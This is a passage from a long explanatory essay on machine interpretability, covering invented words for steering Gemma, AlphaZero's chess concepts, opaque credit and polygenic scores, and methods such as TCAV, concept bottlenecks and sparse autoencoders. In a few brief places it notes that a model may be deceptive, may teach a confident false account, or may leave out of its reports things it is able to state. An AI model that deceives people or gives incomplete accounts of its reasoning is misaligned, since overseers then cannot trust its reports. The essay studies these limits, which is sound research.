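In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could also explain such words. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma what each word meant. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way.

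On average, the new words moved Gemma's answers 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. Gemma's longer descriptions of the words moved them 83% of the way, so most of the descriptions captured what it had learned. But some failed badly. For a word that made Gemma use "like" very often, the description achieved only 32%, compared with 103% for the word itself. Single-word synonyms averaged only 39%, even when the researchers chose the best synonym for each concept.

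Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers, and it worked surprisingly well. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, the same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to four. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it reliably shortens both models' answers, but people don't take it to mean brevity.

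A description passes the test if it has the right effect on a model, even when it would mislead a human reader. To find out whether a description conveys a concept to people, researchers would have to give it to people and see whether they can predict the model's behaviour, which neither study did. Most of the concepts they tested were already familiar to humans, which made it possible to check the results but provides little evidence about concepts that only machines have. The follow-up did include a less familiar concept, answers that a stronger model would rate as more probable. Training a new word for this concept allowed Gemma to produce such answers, while a few examples in the prompt generally did not. It is still unclear whether a person could learn what that word means.

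### Teaching through dialogue

The grandmasters could see what AlphaZero would play, but it couldn't detect their misunderstandings. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the learning stage, so they can see why their plans fail. The researchers also had to limit the players' study time, and suspect that more time would have produced deeper insights.

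*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* goes further, proposing that language models teach people through conversation. It borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can do with guidance but not yet alone. A good tutor has to work out where that zone lies for each learner. In the paper's hypothetical example, a language-model version of AlphaZero detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play. It then introduces a new concept under an invented name, sets puzzles to suit the player, and answers questions.

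This would address a weakness of the grandmaster study, which gave every player the same kind of lesson. The same theory helps explain why Schut and colleagues chose champions, the people most likely to be able to learn AlphaZero's concepts. They expect that other players might need to be taught differently. A tutor that adapts to each learner could teach a weaker player the intermediate ideas that a champion already has.

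However, the imagined tutor would need access to the concept as well as fluency in chess language. When Press and Golubev asked language models directly what distinguished a good chess move from a weaker one, the models mostly picked out superficial details. A tutor with the same weakness could teach a confident but false account, and adapting that account to the learner might only make it more persuasive. According to the proposal itself, dialogue is a poor fit for high-stakes uses in which a model might be deceptive, and it may leave out important parts of the model's behaviour.

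Evaluation is also harder because each lesson changes with the learner's replies. Researchers could still assign some learners to a tutor that teaches the concept and others to one that discusses random positions from the same games, then give everyone the same new puzzles without the tutor. To test whether learners can state the concept as well as use it, researchers could ask each of them to write it down, then see whether the description helps someone who has had no lessons.

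## Models with every weight visible and no reason to give

Schut and colleagues had to search AlphaZero's activations for concepts before they could try to teach any. Other models need no search, because anyone can read every weight and redo the arithmetic. Even so, there may be no reason that anyone could give a person for the model's judgment of them.

Suppose a lender scores loan applications on 2,000 yes-or-no features. Each feature adds or subtracts 0.05, and a standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the total s into an estimated chance of approval. An applicant with 980 features in their favour and 1,020 against has a net 40 against, which gives a score of −2.0 and an estimated chance of 12%.

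If the applicant asks why, the lender could truthfully name four features that counted against them, but those four account for only 0.2 of the 2.0 shortfall. Reversing a feature moves the score by 0.1, because a subtraction becomes an addition. Reversing all four would therefore raise the chance of approval only to 17%, and reaching 50% would take 20 reversals. The lender could have chosen any of about 45 billion sets of four with equal justification, and 980 features of exactly the same weight count in the applicant's favor. An applicant with the opposite tally would have nearly as many features against them and an 88% chance of approval.

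Every weight in such a model is visible, and every feature could be a concept people can name, such as owning a car. An applicant still has no reason for the decision because no small set of features determined it.

### The sum, the group and the training data

The most faithful answer is that the applicant's total was too low. But this is true of everyone the lender refuses, so the applicant learns little more than that they were refused. Adding the tally helps slightly, because it shows that the features were almost evenly balanced and that there was no single serious fault. If the features were independent coin tosses, about 19% of applicants would have a tally this bad or worse, so there may be nothing distinctive about this applicant.

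A group of features sometimes makes a better reason. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 features concern past repayments, and 120 of these count against the applicant and 80 count for them. That group contributes −2.0, and the other 1,800 features cancel out. "Your repayment record" would then be a good reason, because people understand it and it accounts for the whole shortfall. But the 40 extra features could instead be spread evenly across ten groups, with 102 against and 98 for in each. Every group would then contribute −0.2, and naming four groups would explain only 0.8 of the 2.0. The lender also has to define the groups before looking at the applicant. Otherwise it could group together whichever features counted against them and call that group the reason.

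The lender might instead point to the training data, in which earlier applications with the same features turned out slightly worse. This explains why a feature has its weight, but not why this applicant failed and another succeeded, because every approval is based on the same data. Each feature is also weak evidence. For someone with a 50% chance, reversing one unfavourable feature raises that chance only to 52.5%.

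### Polygenic scores

Medicine already uses sums far longer than this one. A polygenic score estimates a person's inherited tendency towards a trait or disease from places in the genome where people's DNA commonly differs. At each place, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular variant. The score is

x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + … + xₙβₙ

where xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i and βᵢ is its weight. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical evaluation of analytic validity of polygenic scores*, calculated scores for 115 traits, most of them from 7,356,518 variants. Scores for heart disease alone range from 27 variants to 6,423,165, according to *Population Heterogeneity and Selection of Coronary Artery Disease Polygenic Scores*.

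Anyone with the list of weights and a person's genetic data can reproduce the polygenic score, but Australia's pathology accreditation council puts such scores in a category of tests whose results the user cannot independently derive or verify. Lin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to measurement, because a laboratory may measure fewer than 10% of the variants directly and infer the rest from other people's genomes. Perfect measurement would solve that part, but a patient who asked for a reason would still get only a sum of seven million terms.

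The scores do predict disease. Hammoura, Åkerlund and colleagues (2026), in *High Polygenic Risk of CAD Is Similar to That of Diabetes*, followed 25,403 Swedish adults for an average of 21 years, and 3,924 had a first coronary event, such as a heart attack. After adjustment for age and sex, people in the top fifth of the score had events at 2.34 times the rate of everyone else. After further adjustment for smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and other familiar risk factors, the rate was still 2.0 times as high. Adding the score to those factors raised the C-index, a counterpart of the AUC for events that happen over time, from 0.75 to 0.77. The gain is modest, but doctors have begun to use such scores. A new American cholesterol guideline lists polygenic risk among the factors to consider when a patient's overall risk is borderline, according to epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline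 shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026).

This heart score is a real test of whether a group of features can serve as a reason. Patel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score improves risk prediction for coronary artery disease*, built it from 32 smaller scores, some for heart disease and others for ten related traits, including blood pressure, diabetes and LDL cholesterol. A doctor could in principle tell a patient that most of their excess risk came from the cholesterol group.

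For many patients, though, the named traits probably explain only a small part of the score. When Patel and colleagues adjusted for measured blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and similar factors, the odds ratio for each standard deviation increase in the score fell only from 2.14 to 2.07. In the Swedish data, the familiar factor most closely related to the score, a blood protein that carries cholesterol, explained 3% of its variation. These figures may understate the role of the named traits, because one measurement in middle age is a rough guide to lifetime cholesterol levels. But much of the score seems to come from variants that affect heart disease in other ways, and calling them "heart disease variants" repeats the prediction without explaining it.

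### Principal reasons for refusing credit

Credit models are harder to examine than polygenic scores because lenders rarely publish them. But under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific principal reasons, at least if the applicant asks. The official commentary on the regulation does not set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. For applications judged by a score, one method it suggests is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average.

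This method works well when a few factors, such as missed payments, account for much of the decision. In the 2,000-feature example, it has no basis for choosing some features over others. If each feature favours half of all applicants, the 1,020 unfavourable ones are all equally far below average. A notice listing four of them would be accurate but would give the applicant a false idea of what had mattered.

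The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing an applicant even if their algorithm was so complex that they could not accurately identify those reasons. A later CFPB circular (2023) said that lenders who use AI may not take their reasons from the checklist on the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons do not reflect why they refused the applicant.

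CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the regulator withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the circular's explicit warning that complexity is no excuse, but it did not change the Act or the regulation, so in 2026 lenders with complex models still owe applicants specific reasons. Neither the circular nor its withdrawal settles what a lender should write when it knows exactly how its model works but no reason is the principal one.

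### Whether people use clear models better

Visible weights may not help people as much as expected, even when there are very few of them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York flats, most of them with help from a model that added up weighted features. The model used two features for some people and eight for others, and within each group some people saw the weights while the rest saw only the predictions. Both models made the same predictions for ordinary flats, so any differences in how people used the predictions for those flats had to come from how the team presented the model.

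People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at working out what it would predict. Selbst and Barocas require at least this ability for understanding a model. But people who saw this model followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although following the model would have improved their estimates.

The team also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models valued it far too highly because they added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the models' weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not, although seeing the bathroom weight should have made the mistake easier to notice.

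The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average. In the third, people made their own estimates before they saw any model, and those who then saw the weights were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment they added a note pointing out which flats were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

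The participants were laypeople doing a short online task, and trained loan officers might do better. But the participants who saw all eight weights did worst on several measures, including predicting the model's output and estimating prices. If eight weights are too many, a printout of 2,000 is unlikely to help an applicant.

### Endgame tables

Some computer systems give answers that are always right and that people can check, but don't explain them. The oldest examples are chess endgame tables. To build one, a programmer lists every possible arrangement of a few pieces, marks the checkmates and works backwards. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that the opponent loses, and a loss if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. The finished table gives the right result for every position and can show how many moves a win takes.

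Programmers have solved every chess ending with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the results overturned established theory. In 1983 Ken Thompson's table showed that two bishops generally beat a knight if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move.

Donald Michie, who proposed the standard of ultra-strong learning, wanted to know whether experts could turn such tables into knowledge of their own. The endgame specialist John Roycroft tried to master the two-bishop ending using Thompson's results, but did not learn to play it reliably. Michie also looked for ways to have computers do part of the work. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) covered the automatic formation of concepts, with chess endings among its subjects. A table contains every fact about an ending, but none of the intermediate ideas,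 such as which squares the defending king must reach, that would let a player manage without the table.

### Machine-checked proofs

In November 2026 mathematicians faced the same problem on a much larger scale. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places certain zeros of a function on a single line, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and published no readable version.

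The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result the next day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions behind the checks: whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it relies on a bug in the part of Lean that does the checking. None of these questions concerns why the hypothesis holds. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

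De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. That is a good account of what mathematicians want from a proof, but a poor reason to refuse to call this one a proof, because the theorem is established and other mathematicians can build on it. In a lecture that McBurnett also quotes, Terence Tao more usefully separates proving a result from understanding it. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

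There is some reason to expect a shorter account of this proof. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the written version runs to about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years.

Unlike the proof, the 2,000-feature score already has a short and complete description (count the features on each side), so further study of the model would not produce a better reason. Researchers could still ask why each feature is linked to the outcome, but that means investigating 2,000 small regularities in the world.

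### Rudin's case for simple models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should avoid this problem in high-stakes decisions by using models they can understand, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that a dataset often permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, known as a Rashomon set. A large set probably contains a simple model, which is the paper's reply to the usual objection that simple models are less accurate. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that simple models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions.

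Rudin's *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains why simple models should perform as well as complex ones when outcomes are partly random. Complex models tend to fit accidents in noisy data and then do worse on new cases, so analysts choose from a simpler range of models, many of which turn out to be about equally good. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. When her team predicted manhole fires and explosions in New York, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The simpler model also let power engineers spot problems in the data.

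Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in images and language, where the right answer is usually not random. She therefore offers no replacement for the networks that classify retinal photographs, but her proposal is a serious one for tables of data about people, such as credit records.

Whether a short version could replace the 2,000-feature score depends on how much the features overlap. If they were independent except for their shared link to the outcome, the full score would have an AUC of about 0.94, while a score using 200 of them would reach only 0.69 and one using 20 would reach 0.56. No short version would then predict nearly as well. If many of the features measured much the same thing, a few could replace the rest. This seems to be true of cholesterol. *Genetic Influence on LDL-Cholesterol Levels* describes polygenic scores with 165, 284, 638 and 1,633 variants that predicted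 cholesterol levels equally well, though even 165 variants are too many for an index card.

Recent comparisons on tables of data give Rudin partial support. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) tested several methods on 24 real datasets. The best, which combines many decision trees, had an average AUC of 0.9094. An explainable boosting machine, an open model that mostly adds up a separate curve for each input, did almost as well, at 0.9080. But it had 2,278 components on average, making it about as long as the lender's score. The paper's two compact models, with roughly 100 components, trailed the leading methods by 0.006 to 0.014 across a wider set of 40 datasets.

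*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a slightly larger gap, with an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and describes its results as evidence against Rudin's view, though not conclusive. Finding the right simple model can also take work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking among them for yes-or-no classification. They compared these methods with one another, so their results don't show how much accuracy people lose by avoiding black boxes.

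Competitive rankings are less favourable to Rudin. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the top ten methods on TabArena, a leading benchmark for tables of data, are all either large networks trained in advance for such tables or systems that automatically tune and combine models. These results make it harder to defend her 2025 claim that complex neural networks had made no progress on many noisy problems. But the rankings use Elo ratings, which reward a model for winning often, even by tiny margins, so a simple model could rank far down the list and still be accurate enough for a lender.

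A compact credit model would at least give applicants principal reasons that accurately explain the lender's decision, which may justify losing one or two hundredths of AUC. But the Rashomon set may contain another simple model, just as accurate, that would give the same applicant different reasons or approve the loan. Polygenic scores for heart disease show how much equally accurate models can disagree about one person. In a large group of Americans, 48 scores had practically equivalent accuracy, yet 84% of the people were in the top fifth for risk on at least one score and in the bottom fifth on at least one other.

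## Measuring how much of a judgment nameable concepts account for

Many models rely partly on concepts that people have words for and partly on something else. Researchers measure the nameable part in several ways. The results are not interchangeable, because some methods test whether a concept matters at all and others measure how much of the model's performance a set of concepts can reproduce.

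### Testing sensitivity to one concept

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) checks whether a network's output responds to a concept a person has chosen. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use the example of zebras and stripes. A researcher collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, runs them through the network and records the activations at one layer. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of activations. The concept vector v points straight across that boundary, towards the striped side.

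The next step is to take each photograph of a zebra and calculate how the network's zebra score would change if its activations moved slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇h(z) · v

Here z stands for the activations that photograph x produces, h is the zebra score, and ∇h(z) lists how fast the score rises with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Any set of photographs yields a vector, even if the photographs have nothing in common. The team therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and accepted a concept only if its TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5.

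The TCAV paper tested the method on networks trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, some of which were wrong. Removing the captions showed how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people who tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

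TCAV can also help explain errors. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs. The network often graded mild disease as moderate, and its output for mild disease was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade.

A TCAV score measures how often a concept has a positive effect on the output, not how large the effect is, so a score of 0.9 for stripes does not mean that stripes account for 90% of the judgment. If a network's output were 10a + 0.01b, where a and b are the strengths of two concepts, both concepts would have a TCAV score of 1, although b would have little effect on the output.

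The vector may also represent something other than its label. When the team made a vector from photographs of chief executives and used it to rank photographs of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because the vector reflected suits and ties.

### Completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score that does measure a share. They start with a set of concept vectors and record how strongly each is present in the activations for an input. They then throw the activations away, train a small network to rebuild them from the concept strengths alone, and pass the rebuilt activations through the rest of the original model. The score is

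completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

If the full model is right 90% of the time, the concepts alone give 80% and guessing gives 50%, completeness is 30/40, or 75%.

A completeness score of 75% doesn't mean that people have 75% of the concepts. Yeh and colleagues describe a model whose inputs are independent coin tosses and whose output depends on whether the number of heads is odd or even. With ten coins, someone who knows nine of the tosses can only guess the output, so nine of the ten concepts have a completeness of 0, while all ten have a completeness of 1.

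TCAV would do no better here. Turning one coin from tails to heads makes "odd" more likely in half the cases and less likely in the other half, so every coin would have a TCAV score of about 0.5, the same score a meaningless concept would get.

Completeness can also overstate how much of a judgment nameable concepts account for. The formula does not require the vectors to mean anything to people, so a large enough set of arbitrary directions could score highly by preserving most of the information in the activations. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add a separate term to their search that favours vectors whose closest examples resemble one another.

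### The retinal case

The same formula works with AUCs in place of accuracies, with 0.5 as chance. For the networks that tell men's retinas from women's, it gives a rough idea of how much of their success the known differences could reproduce.

| Human concepts | AUC | Network | AUC | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita's 2020 formula | 0.78 | Poplin's | 0.97 | 60% |
| Yamashita's 2020 formula | 0.78 | Munk's, in Bern | 0.80 | 93% |
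| Delavari's trained observers | 0.66 | Poplin's | 0.97 | 34% |
| Delavari's trained observers | 0.66 | Delavari's, on one test set | 0.73 | 70% |
| Delavari's trained observers | 0.66 | Delavari's, on another | 0.66 | 100% |

Delavari's observers saw pairs of eye photographs, one from a man and one from a woman, and correctly picked the man's about 66% of the time. If they picked whichever eye looked more masculine, this figure can stand in for an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen man's eye scores higher than a randomly chosen woman's. The match is imperfect because people could compare the two photographs directly, while a network scores each one alone. Accuracy on single photographs would be lower, at about 61% if the impressions of masculinity followed bell curves of equal width for men's and women's eyes.

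The percentages in the table are only illustrations, because the numerator and denominator of each fraction mostly come from different photographs. Yamashita's participants were young, Poplin's were middle-aged or older, and many of the Bern eyes were diseased, so sex may be easier to tell in some of these groups. A proper calculation would require testing the formula and the network on the same eyes.

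The result also depends on the choice of scale. If each sex difference were independent and had a strength of 0.30, as in the earlier example, 13 of them would give an AUC of 0.78 and roughly 80 would give 0.97. Yamashita's formula could then be 60% complete by AUC while using the equivalent of a sixth of the features.

Even a completeness of 100% on the same photographs would not show that people and the network used the same features. If men's and women's eyes differed in 26 such ways, a formula could use 13 of them and a network the other 13, and both would have an AUC of 0.78 without sharing any. A better test is to check, separately for men's and women's eyes, whether the formula predicts which ones the network scores as more masculine. The original version of completeness is less prone to this problem because it takes the concepts from the network's activations and uses the network's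 own final layers to reach the answer.

### Forcing a model to judge through named concepts

Researchers can also build a model that has to use named concepts, instead of measuring concepts in a finished model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network in two. The first half estimates a list of named concepts from the image, and the second half computes the final answer from those estimates alone. In principle, all of the model's accuracy must therefore come from the named concepts.

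One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. Its typical error on a four-level scale was 0.42 to 0.44, depending on how they trained it, against 0.44 for a standard network. Another model identified 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Its error rate was 24.0% when they trained its two halves separately and 19.9% when they trained them together, against 17.5% for a standard network. By the completeness formula, the bird attributes account for 92% of the standard network's performance with separate training and 97% with joint training.

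Both tasks suit the method unusually well. Radiologists use the ten clinical concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so the correct answer already depends largely on human concepts. For the birds, the team gave every member of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so the list of attributes is almost enough to identify the species. Nobody assigned the sex labels for retinal images by looking at the retina, and there is no reason to expect a list of known retinal features to work as well for predicting sex.

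### Leakage

A bottleneck model can also use information that its named concepts are not supposed to contain, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. A model that used only those answers could do no better than 50% accuracy, but theirs reached 69%.

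It could do this because the first half of the model passed on probabilities rather than a plain yes or no. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability than one that doesn't, so the probability carries some information about the digit's shape. The team had trained the first half without reference to odd and even numbers, so leakage can occur even when training does not reward it.

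Training both halves together can make leakage much worse. In another experiment, the label was positive when at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were positive. A network given the true values of two of the concepts had an AUC of 0.875. A bottleneck model with places for only those two reached 0.999. By the completeness formula, the two concepts account for 75% of a perfect model's performance, but leakage makes them appear to account for nearly all of it.

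*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) offers a formula for the excess. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control* compares the model's probabilities, ĉ, with the plain yes-or-no concepts, c:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer y in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. In the three-concept example, knowing the true values of two concepts settles the answer half the time and leaves it as uncertain as a fair coin toss the other half, so H(y | c) is 0.5 bits. The probabilities in the leaky model remove almost all of that uncertainty.

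One remedy is to round each probability to yes or no before passing it on. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that models that do this by definition cannot leak, because they learn the concepts separately from the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that yes-or-no answers to even a modest number of meaningless questions captured more about the images than the researchers expected. Together, the answers can narrow down what an image looks like, even though each one reveals little.

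*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should not try to remove all leakage, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model cannot reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" is missing from its list, and forbidding leakage would make it less accurate without making its explanations complete. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept leakage as long as the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts.

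This advice is reasonable for building a useful model that people can correct, but it doesn't help measure how much of a judgment the named concepts account for, because benign leakage inflates that figure as much as harmful leakage does.

### Named concepts plus a remainder

Researchers can also build a model that routes part of each judgment through named concepts and the rest through a second channel, usually called a residual, and then compare the two.

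Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, did this with Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. They used an automatic system to label text with more than 33,000 named concepts. Before the model chooses a word, it splits its activations into three parts, and each possible word's score is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unknown concepts + residual

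During training, the unknown concepts learn to reproduce whatever the named ones leave out, and the residual contains anything still missing. The design is practical, since Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

The contributions add up exactly to a word's score, but they are awkward to express as percentages because they can have opposite signs. If the named concepts contribute 9, the unknown ones −4 and the residual 1, the score is 6 and the named concepts' share is 150%.

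Madsen and colleagues report that larger models' predictions depend more on concepts and less on the residual. This is encouraging, but a smaller residual does not necessarily mean that named concepts account for more, since the unknown concepts can make up the difference. The unknown concepts include machine-only ones, if there are any, and every familiar idea missing from the list of 33,000.

Information can also leak between the channels. The team warns that training can push the named concepts to carry other information, and they counter this by sometimes substituting the correct labels for the model's own estimates. The residual can also carry information about the named concepts, so when a user corrects a bird's wing colour, the residual may still contain the old colour. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model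 that learns how the residual varies with the named concepts, so that correcting a concept also shifts the residual. This makes corrections more effective, but it also means that the residual partly reflects the named concepts.

*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) points out that most standard datasets are poor tests of concept-residual models because they come with complete lists of concepts. The residual then has no missing information to supply, so researchers can't tell whether a method that reduces leakage also stops the residual from supplying information that the concepts lack.

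### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a harder test than birds or knees because it learned without human games or labels. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked in its network for more than a hundred human chess concepts, including parts of the evaluation formula in Stockfish 8, an older version whose programmers wrote that formula by hand. For each concept, they trained a probe, a weighted sum of a limited number of activations that tries to predict the concept's value. They scored most of the probes for numerical concepts by

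r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

Many probes did well. The 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports an r² above 0.75 in the middle of the network for Stockfish's overall score of a position. The probe could therefore recover most of a human-written evaluation from AlphaZero's activations. This doesn't mean that human concepts explain three-quarters of AlphaZero's judgment, because AlphaZero could contain all of that information and still base its own evaluation largely on something else.

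A probe may also detect a correlated concept instead of the one it is meant to detect. The preprint gives the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its king to check, a position in which several concepts change together.

McGrath and colleagues did try the direction that matters here. They fitted a formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation of a position, v, from six of Stockfish's concepts:

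v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, the range of AlphaZero's evaluations. The concepts were material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. Material had most of the weight early in training, and king safety, threats and mobility became important later. When the team used only piece counts, the weights settled close to the piece values in chess books.

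These results are good evidence that AlphaZero's evaluation tracks familiar ideas. They do not show how much of the evaluation those ideas account for, because the article's main text reports the formula's weights but not how closely the formula fits. For example, a formula that gives king safety a weight of 0.5 could predict AlphaZero's evaluations almost perfectly or badly.

The team also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. AlphaZero's network seems to look slightly ahead in the middle of an exchange, while Stockfish does this only in its search. The average error alone would not have shown this difference.

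### Reading the activations of language models

Researchers cannot list in advance every concept that a language model might use, so many of them let a program propose the list. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large collection of directions and rebuilds each set of activations by adding up only a few of them. People, or another language model, then look at the texts that make a direction active and try to name it. The part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild is

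unexplained share = (squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

Suppose the average activations are (0, 0), the real ones are (3, 1) and the autoencoder rebuilds them as (3, 0). The squared error is 1 out of 10, so the unexplained share is 10%. But if the next layer uses only the second activation, that 10% contains all the information the layer uses. A fairer test is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting text.

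Even the share that an autoencoder does rebuild may not all be nameable, because some directions have no clear meaning. A direction with a convincing name may also have little effect on the model's calculation. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues that found limited effects for sparse autoencoder directions that matched understandable features of the input. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the autoencoder.

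Natural language autoencoders describe a set of activations in ordinary language rather than with a list of directions, then reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The more closely the reconstruction matches the original activations, the more information the description has preserved.

This is closer to what people want from an explanation, but the score does not involve a human reader. A description could rebuild the activations well because its wording acts as a code between the two halves of the system. Similarly, the word "lack" made two Google models give short answers, although people would not take it to mean brevity. To rule this out, researchers could reword the descriptions without changing their meaning and check whether they still rebuild the activations, or ask people to predict the model's behaviour from them.

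Pierucci and colleagues also describe the Jacobian Lens, a method that looks for patterns of activity that make particular words more likely later in the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations it finds J-space. The model could put these representations into words, but they make up only part of its internal activity. Comparing J-space with the rest is therefore a way to estimate how much of that activity the model could report in words.

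That would still differ from the share that people can understand. A model might process grammar in a way that any linguist would recognise but be unable to report it. And a model that can report something may still leave it out, as the experiments with hints in multiple-choice questions showed.

### Searching for human concepts

Most of these tools begin with a concept a person supplies. TCAV needs a set of examples, a bottleneck model needs labels, and a probe needs a target. Pierucci and colleagues argue that the many successful searches for human concepts in networks are not "an unbiased census of model representations", because people found the familiar concepts they were looking for.

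Suppose a network uses 1,000 distinctions, and people have concepts for 300 of them. A team that tests for 100 human concepts and finds 90 has a success rate of 90%, and that rate would be the same if the network used 10,000 distinctions. Letting a program propose the directions helps, but the results can still be biased toward human concepts if researchers keep only the directions they can name.

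Completeness and residuals are less vulnerable to this because they compare the named concepts with the model's full performance. If the list leaves out something important, the score falls. But the shortfall includes human concepts that researchers didn't think to test or measured badly, as well as any machine-only concepts.

McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations both for a list of human concepts and for recurring patterns, using a method for the second search that had no information about chess ideas. The preprint describes 36 patterns for each of the network's 20 layers, or 720 in all. Some were easy to recognise, such as one that counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. The team suggests that it may have allowed the wrong number of patterns, or that some patterns make sense only in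 relation to earlier layers, so the unexplained patterns need not be concepts that people lack. The results for the listed concepts alone would not have revealed that these patterns existed.

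## Counterfactual explanations and recourse when the decisive features cannot be seen or changed

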